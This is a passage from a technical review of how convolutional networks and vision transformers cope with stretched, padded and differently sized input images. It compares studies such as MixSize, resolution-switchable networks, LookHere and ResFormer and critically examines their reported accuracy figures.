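Stretching and padding differ by at most 0.23 points. Repeated training runs varied by about 0.1 points on RVL-CDIP and 0.05 on ANDOC, so stretching may have a small real advantage at 227 pixels. The last column comes from networks with pyramid pooling, which received undistorted, unpadded pages. On RVL-CDIP at 384 pixels, they scored 2.2 points lower than networks with the same pooling trained on stretched pages. The undistorted arrays had at most as many pixels as the square ones, which could explain some of the gap.

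All these networks trained on pages randomly slanted by up to 10 degrees, a transformation called shearing. Tensmeyer and Martinez suggest that this made the networks tolerant of stretching. This is plausible, because a 10-degree slant stretches a page by about 19% along one diagonal relative to the other. But they didn't repeat the comparison without shearing, and the networks also trained on stretched pages throughout.

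Documents may be an easy case, since a squashed letter still has its heading at the top. Cells are a harder one, because doctors use a cell's proportions in diagnosis. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Is the aspect ratio of cells important in deep learning?*, compared stretching with padding on 4,049 pictures of cervical cells in five categories. They trained 22 models on each version, 18 of them convolutional networks and four of them transformers or hybrids. One picture of 148×95 pixels, for example, became a 224×224 square in the stretched version. The table gives the accuracy with stretching minus the accuracy with padding:

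| Test | Average difference | Models better with stretching | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | −0.31 points | 12 of 22 | −6.81 to +3.34 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −1.91 points | 3 of 22 | −5.00 to +2.07 |
| Single split, with flipped and rotated copies | −0.22 points | 8 of 22 | −2.60 to +2.60 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to changes in the cells' proportions, but their cross-validation results support this less well than their single-split results do. With 808 test pictures in the single split, the sampling error on one accuracy figure is about 0.9 points, so most of the differences for individual models mean little. In cross-validation, which trains and tests each model on five different divisions of the data, stretching lowered accuracy for 19 of the 22 models, and ResNet-50 lost 5 points.

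The researchers padded every picture to a square as wide as the longest side in the whole collection, then shrank all the squares to 224 pixels wide. Small cells therefore stayed small relative to large ones, whereas stretching made every picture fill the square. The extra accuracy with padding could come from this information about cell size as well as from the preserved shapes. Padding also left fewer pixels for each small cell, which would tend to lower accuracy. Because the two methods differ in more than distortion, the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

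The best method can also change with the shape of the array. In *Streak detection in the VST/OmegaCAM archive using deep learning*, Rachith, Hellmich and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to tell satellite trails in telescope images from false alarms. They rotated each candidate to make the streak horizontal, then cut out a strip 200 pixels high and as long as the streak required. They tested stretching and two kinds of padding in 144×144 and 640×64 arrays, with three training runs for each combination. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of reported streaks that are real with the share of real streaks found.

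Side padding, which matches the strip's height to the array and adds blank pixels at the ends, worked best in the square array, where its best run reached an F1 of 0.965. Stretching worked best in the long array, where its best run reached 0.961. The 0.004 gap is small for three runs, and both scores come from the validation pictures used to choose the method.

The result is also weaker support for preserving shape than it first appears. The long array matches the average strip's shape, so stretching hardly distorts a typical streak there. An average strip resized to a height of 144 pixels would be about 1,440 pixels long, and the description of side padding doesn't explain how it would fit in the square array. Rachith and colleagues suggest that the compact square concentrates the signal and reduces noise, which implies that long strips were compressed in some way. A horizontal line also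 stays horizontal when squeezed horizontally, so distortion matters less in this task than it would in recognising a dog.

### Stretching only the test images

Stretching reduces accuracy much more when it first appears at test time. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) measured this on ultrasound scans in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*. Their network outlines the fetal head rather than classifying images, and software fits an ellipse to the outline to calculate the head's circumference.

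The training scans came from hospital machines and had an aspect ratio of 1.5. Training included flips, rotations and uniform changes of size, but no stretching. The test scans came from a cheap handheld probe whose frames measure 987×1424 pixels, a ratio of 0.69. Resizing these frames directly to the network's input shape compresses the head along one axis by about 2.3 times, according to the paper, although the stated dimensions give 2.2. Gao and colleagues ran the same five trained networks on 18 cases with three kinds of preparation:

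| Preparation | Average error | Variation between the five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct resizing | 49.45 mm | 12.03 mm |
| Padding to fit | 16.59 mm | 0.57 mm |
| Two-pass crop | 16.12 mm | 0.62 mm |

The two-pass method finds the head in a padded frame, then crops a region of the right shape around it and runs the network again. Relative to the average head circumference of 312 mm, the error was about 16% for direct resizing and about 5% for the other two methods.

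Direct resizing made the measured head circumference too small in every case. The researchers attribute this to fitting the ellipse to a compressed head, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they converted each outline back to the frame's original proportions before fitting the ellipse. A correct outline of a squashed head would have given the right circumference, so the network must have drawn the outline wrongly. The large variation between the five networks fits with that.

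Padding left about 54% of the array blank, more than for a widescreen frame in a square array, and the training scans had no blank bands. It still reduced the error by 33 mm. Enlarging the head again with the two-pass crop reduced the error by only another 0.47 mm, which is less than the variation between networks. For this task, distortion added far more error than blank space or a smaller object did. The sample is small, and a measurement of size depends on shape more directly than a class label does, so the threefold difference is a poor guide to how much accuracy classifiers lose.

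Most of this harm probably comes from the mismatch between training and test images. A network trained on heads compressed in the same way could learn to outline them, as the document classifiers learned to recognise stretched pages, but the ultrasound study didn't include such a network.

### Changing only the shape of the array

A non-square array avoids distortion, but its shape may itself be unfamiliar. Facil, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *CAM-Convs*, tested this in networks that estimate how far each point in a picture is from the camera. They generated landscape, portrait and square arrays from the same panoramic images, so the scenes stayed the same. The table gives the typical error in distance (root mean square error), where lower is better:

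| Training arrays | Tested on 256×192 | Tested on 192×256 |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape as the test | 0.460 m | 0.412 m |
| Opposite orientation only | 0.510 m | 0.440 m |
| Both orientations | 0.484 m | 0.436 m |
| Three shapes, all resized to 256×192 | 0.742 m | 0.622 m |

Switching between landscape and portrait images raised the error by 11% in one direction and 7% in the other. Testing on square 224×224 images raised it by only 2% to 4%. Training on both orientations removed about half of the increase for landscape images but little of it for portrait ones. Changing the image's shape also changed how much of the scene fitted into its width and height, and Facil and colleagues attribute the losses to this change in context.

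Resizing all the training pictures to one shape was much worse, raising the error by 61% and 51%. For documents, by contrast, stretching in training did no harm. Stretching is a particular problem for depth estimation because an object's apparent size is evidence of its distance. That evidence becomes unreliable if the same chair can be narrow in one training picture and wide in another. A classifier has to give both chairs the same label, so it can learn to ignore the difference.

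### Training for varied proportions

Whether a network can learn to handle stretching therefore depends partly on how consistent the stretching is. If every training picture comes from the same 16:9 camera, stretching distorts them all in the same way. The distortion varies when the pictures have many different shapes, so the network has to learn several versions of each object.

*Aspect-ratio augmentation* prepares a network for this distortion by varying it during training. The default random resized crop already varies it to a limited extent. Widening the crop's range of aspect ratios to between 9/16 and 16/9 would include the distortion of stretched widescreen frames and upright phone videos. The experiments on object size suggest that this should help within the new range and do little beyond it. However, they didn't vary proportions, and none of the comparisons above tests the wider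 range.

Such training also has a drawback when proportions carry useful information, as they do for cervical cells. *Adaptive Fractional Dilated Convolution Network for Image Aesthetics Assessment* describes a network that rates the visual appeal of photographs, for which composition matters. The network adapts its filters to each photograph's original aspect ratio. Ordinary ImageNet training conflicts with this design because it teaches the network to disregard distortion, so the researchers retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without distorting the pictures. The paper reports that, from this starting point, the adaptive filters outperformed ordinary convolution.

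## Training convolutional networks on several input sizes

Varied-size training is meant to make a network less sensitive to input size, just as training on a wider range of crop shapes makes it less sensitive to stretching. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried several ways of training one convolutional network on up to eight input sizes. They all report higher accuracy within the range of training sizes. Outside that range the results are mixed, and most of the varied-size networks took more computation to train than each single-size network they outperformed.

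### An early test on documents

In a 2017 study of document classifiers, Tensmeyer and Martinez compared training on single and variable image sizes. They first trained networks at single sizes between 32 and 512 pixels, with wider layers and larger filters for larger inputs. On scanned office documents, the 384-pixel network reached 90.8% accuracy. They then resized each training page to a random size within a range, and a network trained on 320 to 512 pixels reached 91.03%.

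The gain of about 0.2 points is only twice the variation they measured between training runs, and it may not come from the varied-size training. They averaged the variable-size network's predictions at 320, 384 and 512 pixels, and averaging several views of a picture often raises accuracy by itself, as it did for Karianakis and colleagues. The comparison also includes no sizes outside the training range.

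### MixSize

Hoffer and colleagues call their 2019 method MixSize. It changes the input size from one training step to the next:

1. Draw an input size S from a fixed list, in which each size has its own probability.
2. Choose the number of different pictures in the batch, B, and the number of randomly altered copies of each picture, D, so that S² × B × D stays roughly constant.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the weights, and rescale it to the recent average length.
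4. After training, recalibrate the batch normalisation statistics for each test size.

For CIFAR pictures, each training step uses a side length of 40 pixels with probability 0.2, 32 with 0.3, 24 with 0.3 or 16 with 0.2, which averages 28 pixels. The original batch has 64 pictures at 32 pixels, or 32² × 64 = 65,536 pixels in total. Computation grows with the number of pixels, so keeping this total constant keeps the computation per step about the same. A step at 16 pixels can therefore use 65,536 / 16² = 256 pictures, while a step at 24 pixels can use about 114 and one at 40 pixels about 41. Alternatively, the 16-pixel step can keep the original 64 pictures and use four altered copies of each.

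The gradient needs rescaling because its length changes with picture size and batch size. Let g be the length of the current gradient and ḡ a running average of recent lengths, updated at each step t by

ḡ_t = αḡ_(t−1) + (1 − α)g_t.

MixSize multiplies the gradient by ḡ_t / g_t, so every update has close to the average length. In a fully trained ResNet-44, gradients from 24-pixel pictures had about 36 times the variance of those from 32-pixel pictures. Hoffer and colleagues found the rescaling useful mainly when the batch size varied, and it lowered test error only slightly.

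Recalibration improved the mixed-size networks considerably, although it had done little for single-size ones. This is probably because batch normalisation uses each batch's own mean and variance during training, which always fit that batch's image size, but uses stored averages at test time. Those averages blend all the training sizes and may fit none of them well.

For ImageNet, the main list was 256 pixels (probability 0.1), 224 (0.1), 128 (0.6) and 96 (0.2), with an average of 144. The table gives accuracy at the standard size, 32 pixels for CIFAR and 224 for ImageNet. "Larger batches" means that small sizes came with more pictures, and "extra copies" that they came with more copies of each picture:

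| Network and dataset | Single size | MixSize, larger batches | MixSize, extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.84% | 94.30% | 94.37% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.85% | 83.08% | 83.52% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.40% | 76.61% | 78.04% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 76.32% | 76.29% | 76.53% |

Mixing sizes rarely lowered accuracy at the main size, and the largest loss was 0.03 points. With larger batches, the ImageNet networks showed no clear accuracy gain, since differences of 0.2 points are about as large as the sampling error. They did train faster, with ResNet-50 needing 169,000 training steps instead of 450,000. The 1.6-point gain in the last column combines varied sizes with about three altered copies of each picture, so we can't credit all of it to varied sizes. A later part of the paper gives 77.14% at 224 pixels for what appears to be the same network,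 which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points.

Hoffer and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 networks at every multiple of 32 from 32 to 416 pixels. The single-size network's accuracy peaked at 76.8% on images slightly larger than its training size and dropped quickly on images smaller than 224 pixels. The MixSize network with an average training size of 144 pixels scored 76.43% at 160 pixels, which equals the single-size network's accuracy at 224 with about half the computation.

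A second MixSize network was trained on eight sizes from 96 to 320 pixels, averaging 208. It beat the single-size network at every test size, including those outside its training range. This doesn't establish that mixing sizes helps outside the range, because a 64-pixel image is closer to the network's smallest training size, 96, than to the single-size network's 224, and a 384-pixel image is closer to its largest, 320. A fair test would compare it with single-size networks trained at 96 and 320 pixels.

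The paper's highest accuracy, 79.27%, comes from training on a third list of sizes, from 128 to 320 pixels, and testing at 288, which was one of the training sizes. Part of the improvement over 76.4% comes from the larger test images, since an ordinary ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels had already reached 78.4% at 288 in the 2019 grid. At the same test size, the advantage is about 0.9 points.

### Running every picture at every size

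MixSize uses one image size per training step. Three other designs from 2019 and 2020 run every picture through the network at several sizes in each step and keep separate batch normalisation layers for each size.

In Scale Calibrated Training, Yu and colleagues resize each batch of crops to every training size, pass all the versions through the same filters and average their errors. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained only at 224 pixels scored 71.1% at that size. Training at 192, 224 and 320 pixels raised this to 71.9% when all sizes shared normalisation and 72.8% when each size had its own. A wider set of sizes gave 71.3% with shared normalisation and 73.2% with separate normalisation. ResNet-50 rose from 77.1% to 78.8% with the wider set and separate normalisation.

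The paper's abstract also claims an 11.5-point gain for ResNet-50 at 128 pixels, but the results table shows that gain for ResNet-18, which rose from 55.3% when trained at 224 pixels to 66.8% with Scale Calibrated Training. For ResNet-50 at 128 pixels, the paper lists 73.3% for a standard network, a figure typical of networks trained at that size, and 73.9% for Scale Calibrated Training. Compared with training a separate network for small images, the gain is closer to 0.6 points.

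Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, use the same basic arrangement with five sizes: 224, 192, 160, 128 and 96 pixels. They add *distillation*, which trains one prediction to imitate another. For each picture, the class scores at the five sizes (z₁ to z₅) combine into a weighted average,

z₀ = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α₅z₅,

which acts as a teacher. Training sets the weights α, and in ResNet-50 they ran from 0.32 for the 224-pixel scores to 0.02 for the 96-pixel ones. The predictions at each size learn to match the teacher and also the predictions at larger sizes. At test time the network runs once, at one size, with that size's normalisation layers.

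Small copies are worth including in the teacher because networks make different mistakes on them than on large copies. When separate ResNet-18 networks were compared, the 96-pixel network was right and the 224-pixel network was wrong on nearly 5% of all validation pictures, about a sixth of the 224-pixel network's mistakes.

Li, Yao and Chen (2020), in *Learning to Learn Parameterized Classification Networks for Scalable Input Images*, let the filters themselves depend on input size. For each convolutional layer, training produces two sets of numbers, W and b, and the filter weights at size S are

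ε × W + b, where ε = 0.1 × S / 32.

This makes ε equal to 0.7 at 224 pixels and 0.3 at 96. In most layers the numbers in W are about half as large as those in b, so a typical weight changes by roughly 20% of b (0.4 × 0.5) between the two sizes. Most of each filter is therefore common to all sizes. This design also uses separate normalisation for each size and distillation from larger sizes to smaller ones.

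The two 2020 papers share two researchers, the same five sizes and nearly identical baselines, so their ResNet-50 results fit in one table. All the test sizes are training sizes for the varied-size networks:

| Test size | Trained at 224 only | Trained at the test size only | Five sizes, shared filters | Shared filters and distillation | Generated filters and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
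| 224 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| 192 | 75.5% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| 160 | 72.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| 128 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| 96 | 54.9% | 70.7% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 72.8% |

With distillation, one network is more accurate than five specialised networks, even when each is tested at its own size. Generating the filters brings no clear advantage in ResNet-50, but it may help smaller networks with small pictures. At 96 pixels, ResNet-18 reached 65.3% with generated filters and 64.1% with shared ones. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, reached 65.1% with generated filters and 63.9% with shared ones. The distillation methods also differ, so the filters may not explain these gains.

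Separate normalisation for each input size matters far more when the filters also vary with size. Li and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 with generated filters but shared normalisation, and its accuracy was 65.0% at 160 pixels, 3.0% at 224 and 1.4% at 96. Training had been stable, so the likely cause is the stored normalisation statistics. They blend all five sizes and therefore fit the middle one best. When Wang and colleagues used shared filters, separate normalisation raised accuracy by only 1.7 points at 224 pixels and 2.3 at 96.

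### Why the smallest size can lose accuracy

Without distillation, training on five sizes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5 points at 96 pixels but raised it by 1.4 to 1.8 points at the other four sizes. MobileNetV2 lost 1.2 points at 96 pixels with shared filters and 0.8 with generated ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in object size. Random resized crop makes objects larger in training than in testing. Adding 96-pixel copies to 224-pixel training lowers the average object size and brings it closer to the size in a 224-pixel test. Adding 224-pixel copies to 96-pixel training raises the average and widens the mismatch. In a ResNet-18 trained on just these two sizes, accuracy rose by 1.6 points at 224 pixels and fell by 0.8 points at 96 pixels.

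They tested the explanation by raising the smallest crop from 8% to 30% of the picture, which reduces the mismatch. The gains at large sizes and the loss at the smallest size both shrank, as expected if the explanation is right.

Distillation reverses the loss, and an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much it contributes. They gave a ResNet-18 separate convolutional layers for each size, which left distillation as the main link between sizes. This network gained 2.0 points over ordinary single-size networks at 96 pixels, 1.5 at 128 and only 0.1 at 224, where no larger copy could act as teacher. Generated filters raised the gains to 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points. Most of the improvement at 96 pixels therefore came with distillation, while nearly all of it at 224 came from training common filters on several sizes.

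### Unseen sizes within the range

A network with separate normalisation layers for each training size has none for a size it wasn't trained on, such as 176 pixels. Wang and colleagues interpolate between the layers for the nearest training sizes, so for 176 they average the values for 160 and 192. Their ResNet-18 kept high accuracy at these intermediate sizes.

For test sizes between two training sizes, Li and colleagues use the filters and normalisation of a neighbouring training size. At 208, 176, 144 and 112 pixels, the better of the two neighbouring settings in their ResNet-50 was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate than the best of five single-size networks, which is close to the gain at the training sizes. Generating filters for the exact test size and recalibrating the normalisation changed a ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 0.5 points, so training sizes 32 pixels apart seem close enough.

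### Sizes outside the range

Above the range, the advantage disappears. The next table compares the ResNet-50 networks trained on 96 to 224 pixels with a single-size network trained at the nearest edge of that range, which is 96 pixels for the first row and 224 for the others:

| Test size | Single size at the nearest edge | Shared filters and distillation | Generated filters and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
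| 64 | 59.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| 288 | 78.4% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

The single-size figures above 224 pixels come from the 2019 grid, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The trend is clearer, with the shared-filter network ahead of the single-size network by about 2 points at 224 pixels and behind it by 0.8 at 448. The object-size explanation would also account for this, because adding smaller training copies moves the average object size further from the large objects in a 448-pixel test. Neither paper tests this explanation. Retuning the last layers of a single-size network for 384 pixels gives 79.0% accuracy, better than either varied-size network.

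Including larger sizes in training is a more direct remedy. When Li and colleagues moved the training range to 160–320 pixels, a ResNet-18 scored 74.5% at 320 pixels, compared with 72.6% for one trained only at that size.

At sizes below the training range, both networks in the table keep an advantage of 2 to 3 points, but distillation may be responsible. At 64 pixels, a MobileNetV2 trained only at 96 pixels scored 46.2%. The version trained on five sizes with generated filters scored 50.4% with distillation and 44.1% without it.

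Training on varied input sizes may help somewhat below the training range, whereas varied object sizes brought no overall benefit outside the range in the digit experiments. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 192 to 320 pixels without distillation, and it scored 65.8% at 128 pixels. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained only at 192 pixels scored 60.5% at 128 pixels. The two results come from different papers, but the gap of about 5 points is too large to dismiss as a difference in training recipes.

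### Computation, training time and extra copies

All four ImageNet methods used the same number of epochs, or passes through the training set, as their main baselines. An epoch costs more when every picture appears at several sizes. Since computation grows with the square of the input size, training at 320, 224 and 192 pixels costs

(320² + 224² + 192²) / 224² ≈ 3.8

times as much per epoch as training at 224 alone. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

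| Method | Computation per epoch, relative to 224 pixels alone | Other differences from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MixSize, extra copies | about 1 | About three altered copies of each picture |
| Scale Calibrated Training, three sizes | 3.8 | Separate normalisation |
| Five sizes, shared filters | 2.8 | Separate normalisation, distillation |
| Five sizes, generated filters | 2.8 | Separate normalisation, distillation, more trainable weights |

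Li and colleagues argue that their comparison is fair because one varied-size network replaces five single-size networks that together take about as much training. That holds for someone who needs all five sizes, but for someone who needs only 224 pixels, the relevant comparison is with a single-size network trained for longer.

They also ran this test, training ResNet-18 baselines for 450 epochs, which took about as long as training the varied-size network. The longer schedule raised accuracy at 224 pixels from 71.0% to 72.6%, almost matching the varied-size network's 72.7%. Most of the apparent gain at the main size therefore came from more training.

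The varied-size network was still more accurate at other sizes. On 96-pixel images it scored 65.3%, compared with 44.4% for the network trained for 450 epochs at 224 pixels. Even a network trained for 450 epochs at 96 pixels reached 63.4%. Longer training also made the 96-pixel network more specialised, lowering its accuracy on 224-pixel images from 58.9% to 53.7%.

Extra views of each picture also explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues replaced the five sizes with five random crops at one size and kept the distillation. In ResNet-18 at 224 pixels, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.1%, while five sizes of the same crop raised it to 73.1%. About half of the improvement therefore came without varying the size, and the same was true at 96 pixels. At 224 pixels, the five same-size crops used more computation than the five sizes did, so the other half of the gain there isn't simply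 due to more computation. At 96 pixels, the crops used only a third as much computation as the five sizes, so computation could explain part of the difference.

### Progressive resizing

*Progressive resizing* also trains on several sizes, but in a fixed order from small to large. Practitioners use it mainly to save training time. The last stage fits the weights and normalisation statistics to one size, so there is little reason to expect the network to handle other sizes as well as one trained on randomly sampled sizes throughout.

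Small pictures take less computation and seem to substitute best for large ones early in training, which supports starting with them, as progressive resizing does. Hoffer and colleagues measured the correlation between gradients from 24-pixel and 32-pixel versions of the same picture. It was 0.2 after one epoch, compared with 0.086 for two different pictures, but had dropped to 0.03 by the end of training.

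However, Hoffer and colleagues found no advantage in increasing the image size over time when they compared it directly with drawing a random size for each epoch or each step. The appendix text reports that random sampling did better, while the figure caption describes the final accuracies as similar. The researchers add that batch normalisation or poor tuning may have held back the small-to-large schedule. The small-to-large schedules in *DailyMAE* also made little difference to accuracy.

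### Uses since 2025

Much larger models now use size sampling throughout training. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a general-purpose vision transformer whose predecessor trained at two sizes. The new version samples from six sizes between 128 and 432 pixels and four between 512 and 1,152. According to the report, this makes quality change more smoothly across sizes and substantially improves it at small ones. The report also describes robust results above the largest training size for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. These results support the method's practical value, but the report doesn't repeat the matched comparisons with ResNets.

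Hospitals record medical scans at different resolutions, so a network can be trained on scans at their native resolutions or on scans resampled to a common one. *Learning from spatially inhomogenous data* (2025) compares the two methods for networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in three dimensions. Resampling made the networks more robust to changes in resolution but significantly reduced their performance on data like the training set. The paper recommends testing both methods on each dataset before choosing one.

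In the ImageNet experiments, every small training picture was a reduced copy of a more detailed original. Some collections instead mix high-resolution pictures with others that exist only at low resolution. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) studies training on such mixtures and measures performance on high-resolution test pictures. Distillation between sizes would be difficult there, since the low-resolution pictures have no sharper versions for the model to learn from.

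## Vision transformers and variable image sizes

With 16-pixel patches, enlarging a vision transformer's input from 224×224 to 448×448 pixels raises the number of tokens from 196 to 784. The network still runs, but it must handle patch positions that never occurred in training. To limit the loss of accuracy, researchers have changed how the network encodes position, trained it on several sizes, or done both.

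### What changes when there are more tokens

The original vision transformer learns one position embedding for each of the 14×14 patches and adds it to that patch's token. A 448×448-pixel input has 28×28 patches, so most of them have no embedding of their own. The usual remedy is *interpolation*, which treats the 14×14 embeddings as a small picture and enlarges it to 28×28. The embeddings of neighbouring patches then differ only about half as much as in training. Suppose an attention head learned to copy information from the patch directly above, using the difference between the two patches' embeddings. At 448 pixels, the same difference occurs two rows up. That is the right place if the objects have also doubled in size, but the embeddings in between did not occur in training.

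Attention can also become more diffuse. A head gives every token j a score s_j and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_N)).

Suppose one patch has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, that patch receives 148/(148 + 195), or 43%, of the attention when there are 196 tokens, and 16% when there are 784. The share going to a whole object doesn't necessarily fall, because a dog that doubles in width and height covers four times as many patches, so dilution is mainly a problem for heads that single out one patch.

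Tian, Wu and colleagues measured the combined effect on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, while developing a remedy that they describe in *ResFormer* (2022). They trained it at 224 pixels and interpolated its position embeddings at other sizes. The ResNet-50 figures below come from the earlier experiments with networks trained at 224 pixels:

| Test size | Tokens in DeiT-S | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
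|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 36 | 17.6% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 64 | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| 224 | 196 | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| 288 | 324 | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| 448 | 784 | 75.9% | 76.6% |

The transformer is more sensitive than ResNet-50 to both larger and smaller images. It gains almost nothing at 288 pixels, where ResNet-50 is most accurate, and loses 4 points at 448. Its accuracy drops sharply between 128 and 96 pixels. Larger versions lose less accuracy. At 96 pixels, the base model scores 27.9% and the tiny one 8.1%.

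Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a DeiT-S at 384 pixels. Its accuracy dropped by 6.2 points when tested at 224 pixels and fell below 30% at 160. The ResNet-50 trained at 384 pixels with random resized crop still reached 48.0% accuracy at 128.

### Position schemes compared at one training size

The choice of position scheme can be tested separately from varied-size training by giving every network the same single training size. Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024), in *LookHere*, did this with a base-size vision transformer and ten schemes. They trained each version on ImageNet at 224 pixels for 150 epochs, tried eight combinations of training settings per scheme, and kept the run that did best on held-out training pictures. The main schemes work as follows:

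- *Learned* embeddings give each of the 196 positions its own vector.
- *Factorised* embeddings give each row and each column a vector and add the two, so a 14×14 grid needs 28 vectors.
- *Learned relative* embeddings add a trained number to each attention score, depending on how many rows and columns separate the two patches.
- A *distance penalty* lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to the distance between them. The full name of this scheme is 2D-ALiBi.
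- *Rotary* embeddings (RoPE) rotate the two vectors whose product gives the attention score.

The rotation makes the score depend on relative position. Rotating the vector for a patch in column i by iθ and the vector for a patch in column j by jθ makes their score depend on the difference, (i − j)θ. Half of each vector encodes columns this way, and the other half encodes rows. Two patches are at most 13 columns apart at 224 pixels but can be 63 apart at 1,024 pixels, which produces angles that training never covered.

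LookHere, the new scheme, combines a distance penalty with a restriction on direction. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score between patches i and j before converting the scores into weights:

penalty = m × distance(i, j) if patch j is in the head's field of view, and infinite otherwise.

The factor m varies between heads and layers. An infinite penalty reduces the attention weight to zero. Eight of the twelve heads in each layer attend in eight compass directions, with fields of view of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, and the other four can attend to the whole image. A head that attends to the right still does so on a larger grid, so it doesn't depend on unfamiliar embeddings for direction.

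The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures without any training above 224 pixels:

| Position scheme | 224 | 320 | 448 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 79.45% | 79.89% | 77.52% | 75.89% | 65.95% | 55.67% |
| Factorised | 79.86% | 79.73% | 76.98% | 74.97% | 63.71% | 50.46% |
| Learned relative | 79.86% | 79.94% | 75.40% | 72.59% | 57.16% | 36.80% |
| Distance penalty | 79.54% | 80.44% | 79.63% | 78.86% | 72.97% | 63.62% |
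| Rotary | 80.38% | 81.40% | 80.47% | 79.23% | 71.28% | 51.41% |
| LookHere, 45 degrees | 81.06% | 82.45% | 82.19% | 81.62% | 78.13% | 73.15% |

The position scheme matters far more at unfamiliar image sizes than at the training size. The schemes differ by less than 2 points at the training size of 224 pixels, but by 36 points at 1,024 pixels, where the number of tokens has risen from 196 to 4,096.

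Rotary embeddings, which many recent models use, are the best of the older schemes up to 512 pixels. At 1,024 they fall behind even ordinary learned embeddings, although Fuller and colleagues used held-out images to tune the rotation speed for each test size. They similarly tuned the distance penalties, but only interpolated the learned and factorised embeddings. This gives the tuned schemes a slight advantage, though tuning LookHere's penalty helped little.

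The distance-penalty scheme is essentially LookHere without the restriction on direction, so the 9.5-point difference between them at 1,024 pixels is good evidence that direction matters. The attention maps also support this. With learned relative embeddings or a distance penalty alone, some heads that gathered information from above a patch at 224 pixels gathered it from elsewhere at larger sizes.

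### Is blur responsible for the loss?

Most ImageNet photographs have to be enlarged to reach 1,024 pixels, so blur could explain part of the drop. To check this, Fuller and colleagues collected 5,000 new photographs, five for each ImageNet category, and cropped them to 1,024×1,024 pixels without enlarging them:

| Position scheme | New photographs, 224 | New photographs, 1,024 | Loss | Loss on ImageNet validation |
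|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 88.28% | 65.14% | 23.1 points | 23.8 points |
| Rotary | 88.78% | 60.30% | 28.5 points | 29.0 points |
| LookHere, 45 degrees | 89.46% | 80.48% | 9.0 points | 7.9 points |

The losses are nearly the same on both sets, so blur is evidently not the main problem. Real extra detail doesn't help a network that can't handle the extra tokens.

Moderate enlargement helps with small objects, which then cover more patches. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the accuracy of the 45-degree version of LookHere rose from 13.4% at 224 pixels to 20.8% at 448. But on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 26.0%, so the best test size depends on the pictures as well as the network.

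Brief retraining removes some of the differences between schemes. Five more epochs at 384 pixels raised accuracy at that size from 79.0% to 81.5% for the network with learned embeddings, and from 82.4% to 83.3% for the 180-degree version of LookHere. Even without retraining, LookHere was more accurate than the retrained network with learned embeddings. All these results come from one model size. LookHere's directions and penalties are designed by hand, although accuracy changed little when the researchers varied them.

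### Several sizes and a new position scheme

ResFormer changes both the training sizes and the position scheme. For every training picture, it makes separate random crops at 224, 160 and 128 pixels and classifies all three. A *consistency loss* also pushes the final class token of each smaller copy towards that of the next larger one. If C stands for the classification error at one size and D for the difference between two class tokens, the training error is

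(C₂₂₄ + C₁₆₀ + C₁₂₈ + D₂₂₄,₁₆₀ + D₁₆₀,₁₂₈) / 3.

The larger copy acts as a fixed teacher in each pair, much like the distillation between sizes in convolutional networks.

ResFormer's position scheme has a global and a local part. The global part describes each patch's position as a fraction of the grid, using sine and cosine waves, and passes the result through a small convolution. The local part adds a 3×3 convolution to every attention layer, so each patch receives information from its immediate neighbours at any grid size. This makes ResFormer partly a convolutional network, so its advantage may not come from position information alone.

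Tian and colleagues also trained ResFormer at single sizes, which helps separate the two changes:

| Test size | DeiT-S, trained at 224 | ResFormer-S, trained at 224 | ResFormer-S, trained at 128, 160 and 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 17.55% | 57.80% | 73.59% |
| 128 | 67.02% | 71.35% | 78.24% |
| 224 | 79.83% | 80.83% | 82.16% |
| 384 | 78.10% | 80.65% | 82.72% |
| 512 | 72.63% | 77.73% | 82.00% |
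| 640 | 63.86% | 73.26% | 80.72% |

Of the 56-point improvement at 96 pixels, 40.3 points come from the new position scheme and 15.8 from training on several sizes. At 640 pixels, the position scheme adds 9.4 points and varied-size training adds 7.5. This split depends on the order in which the changes are added, because varied-size training might help an ordinary DeiT-S by a different amount.

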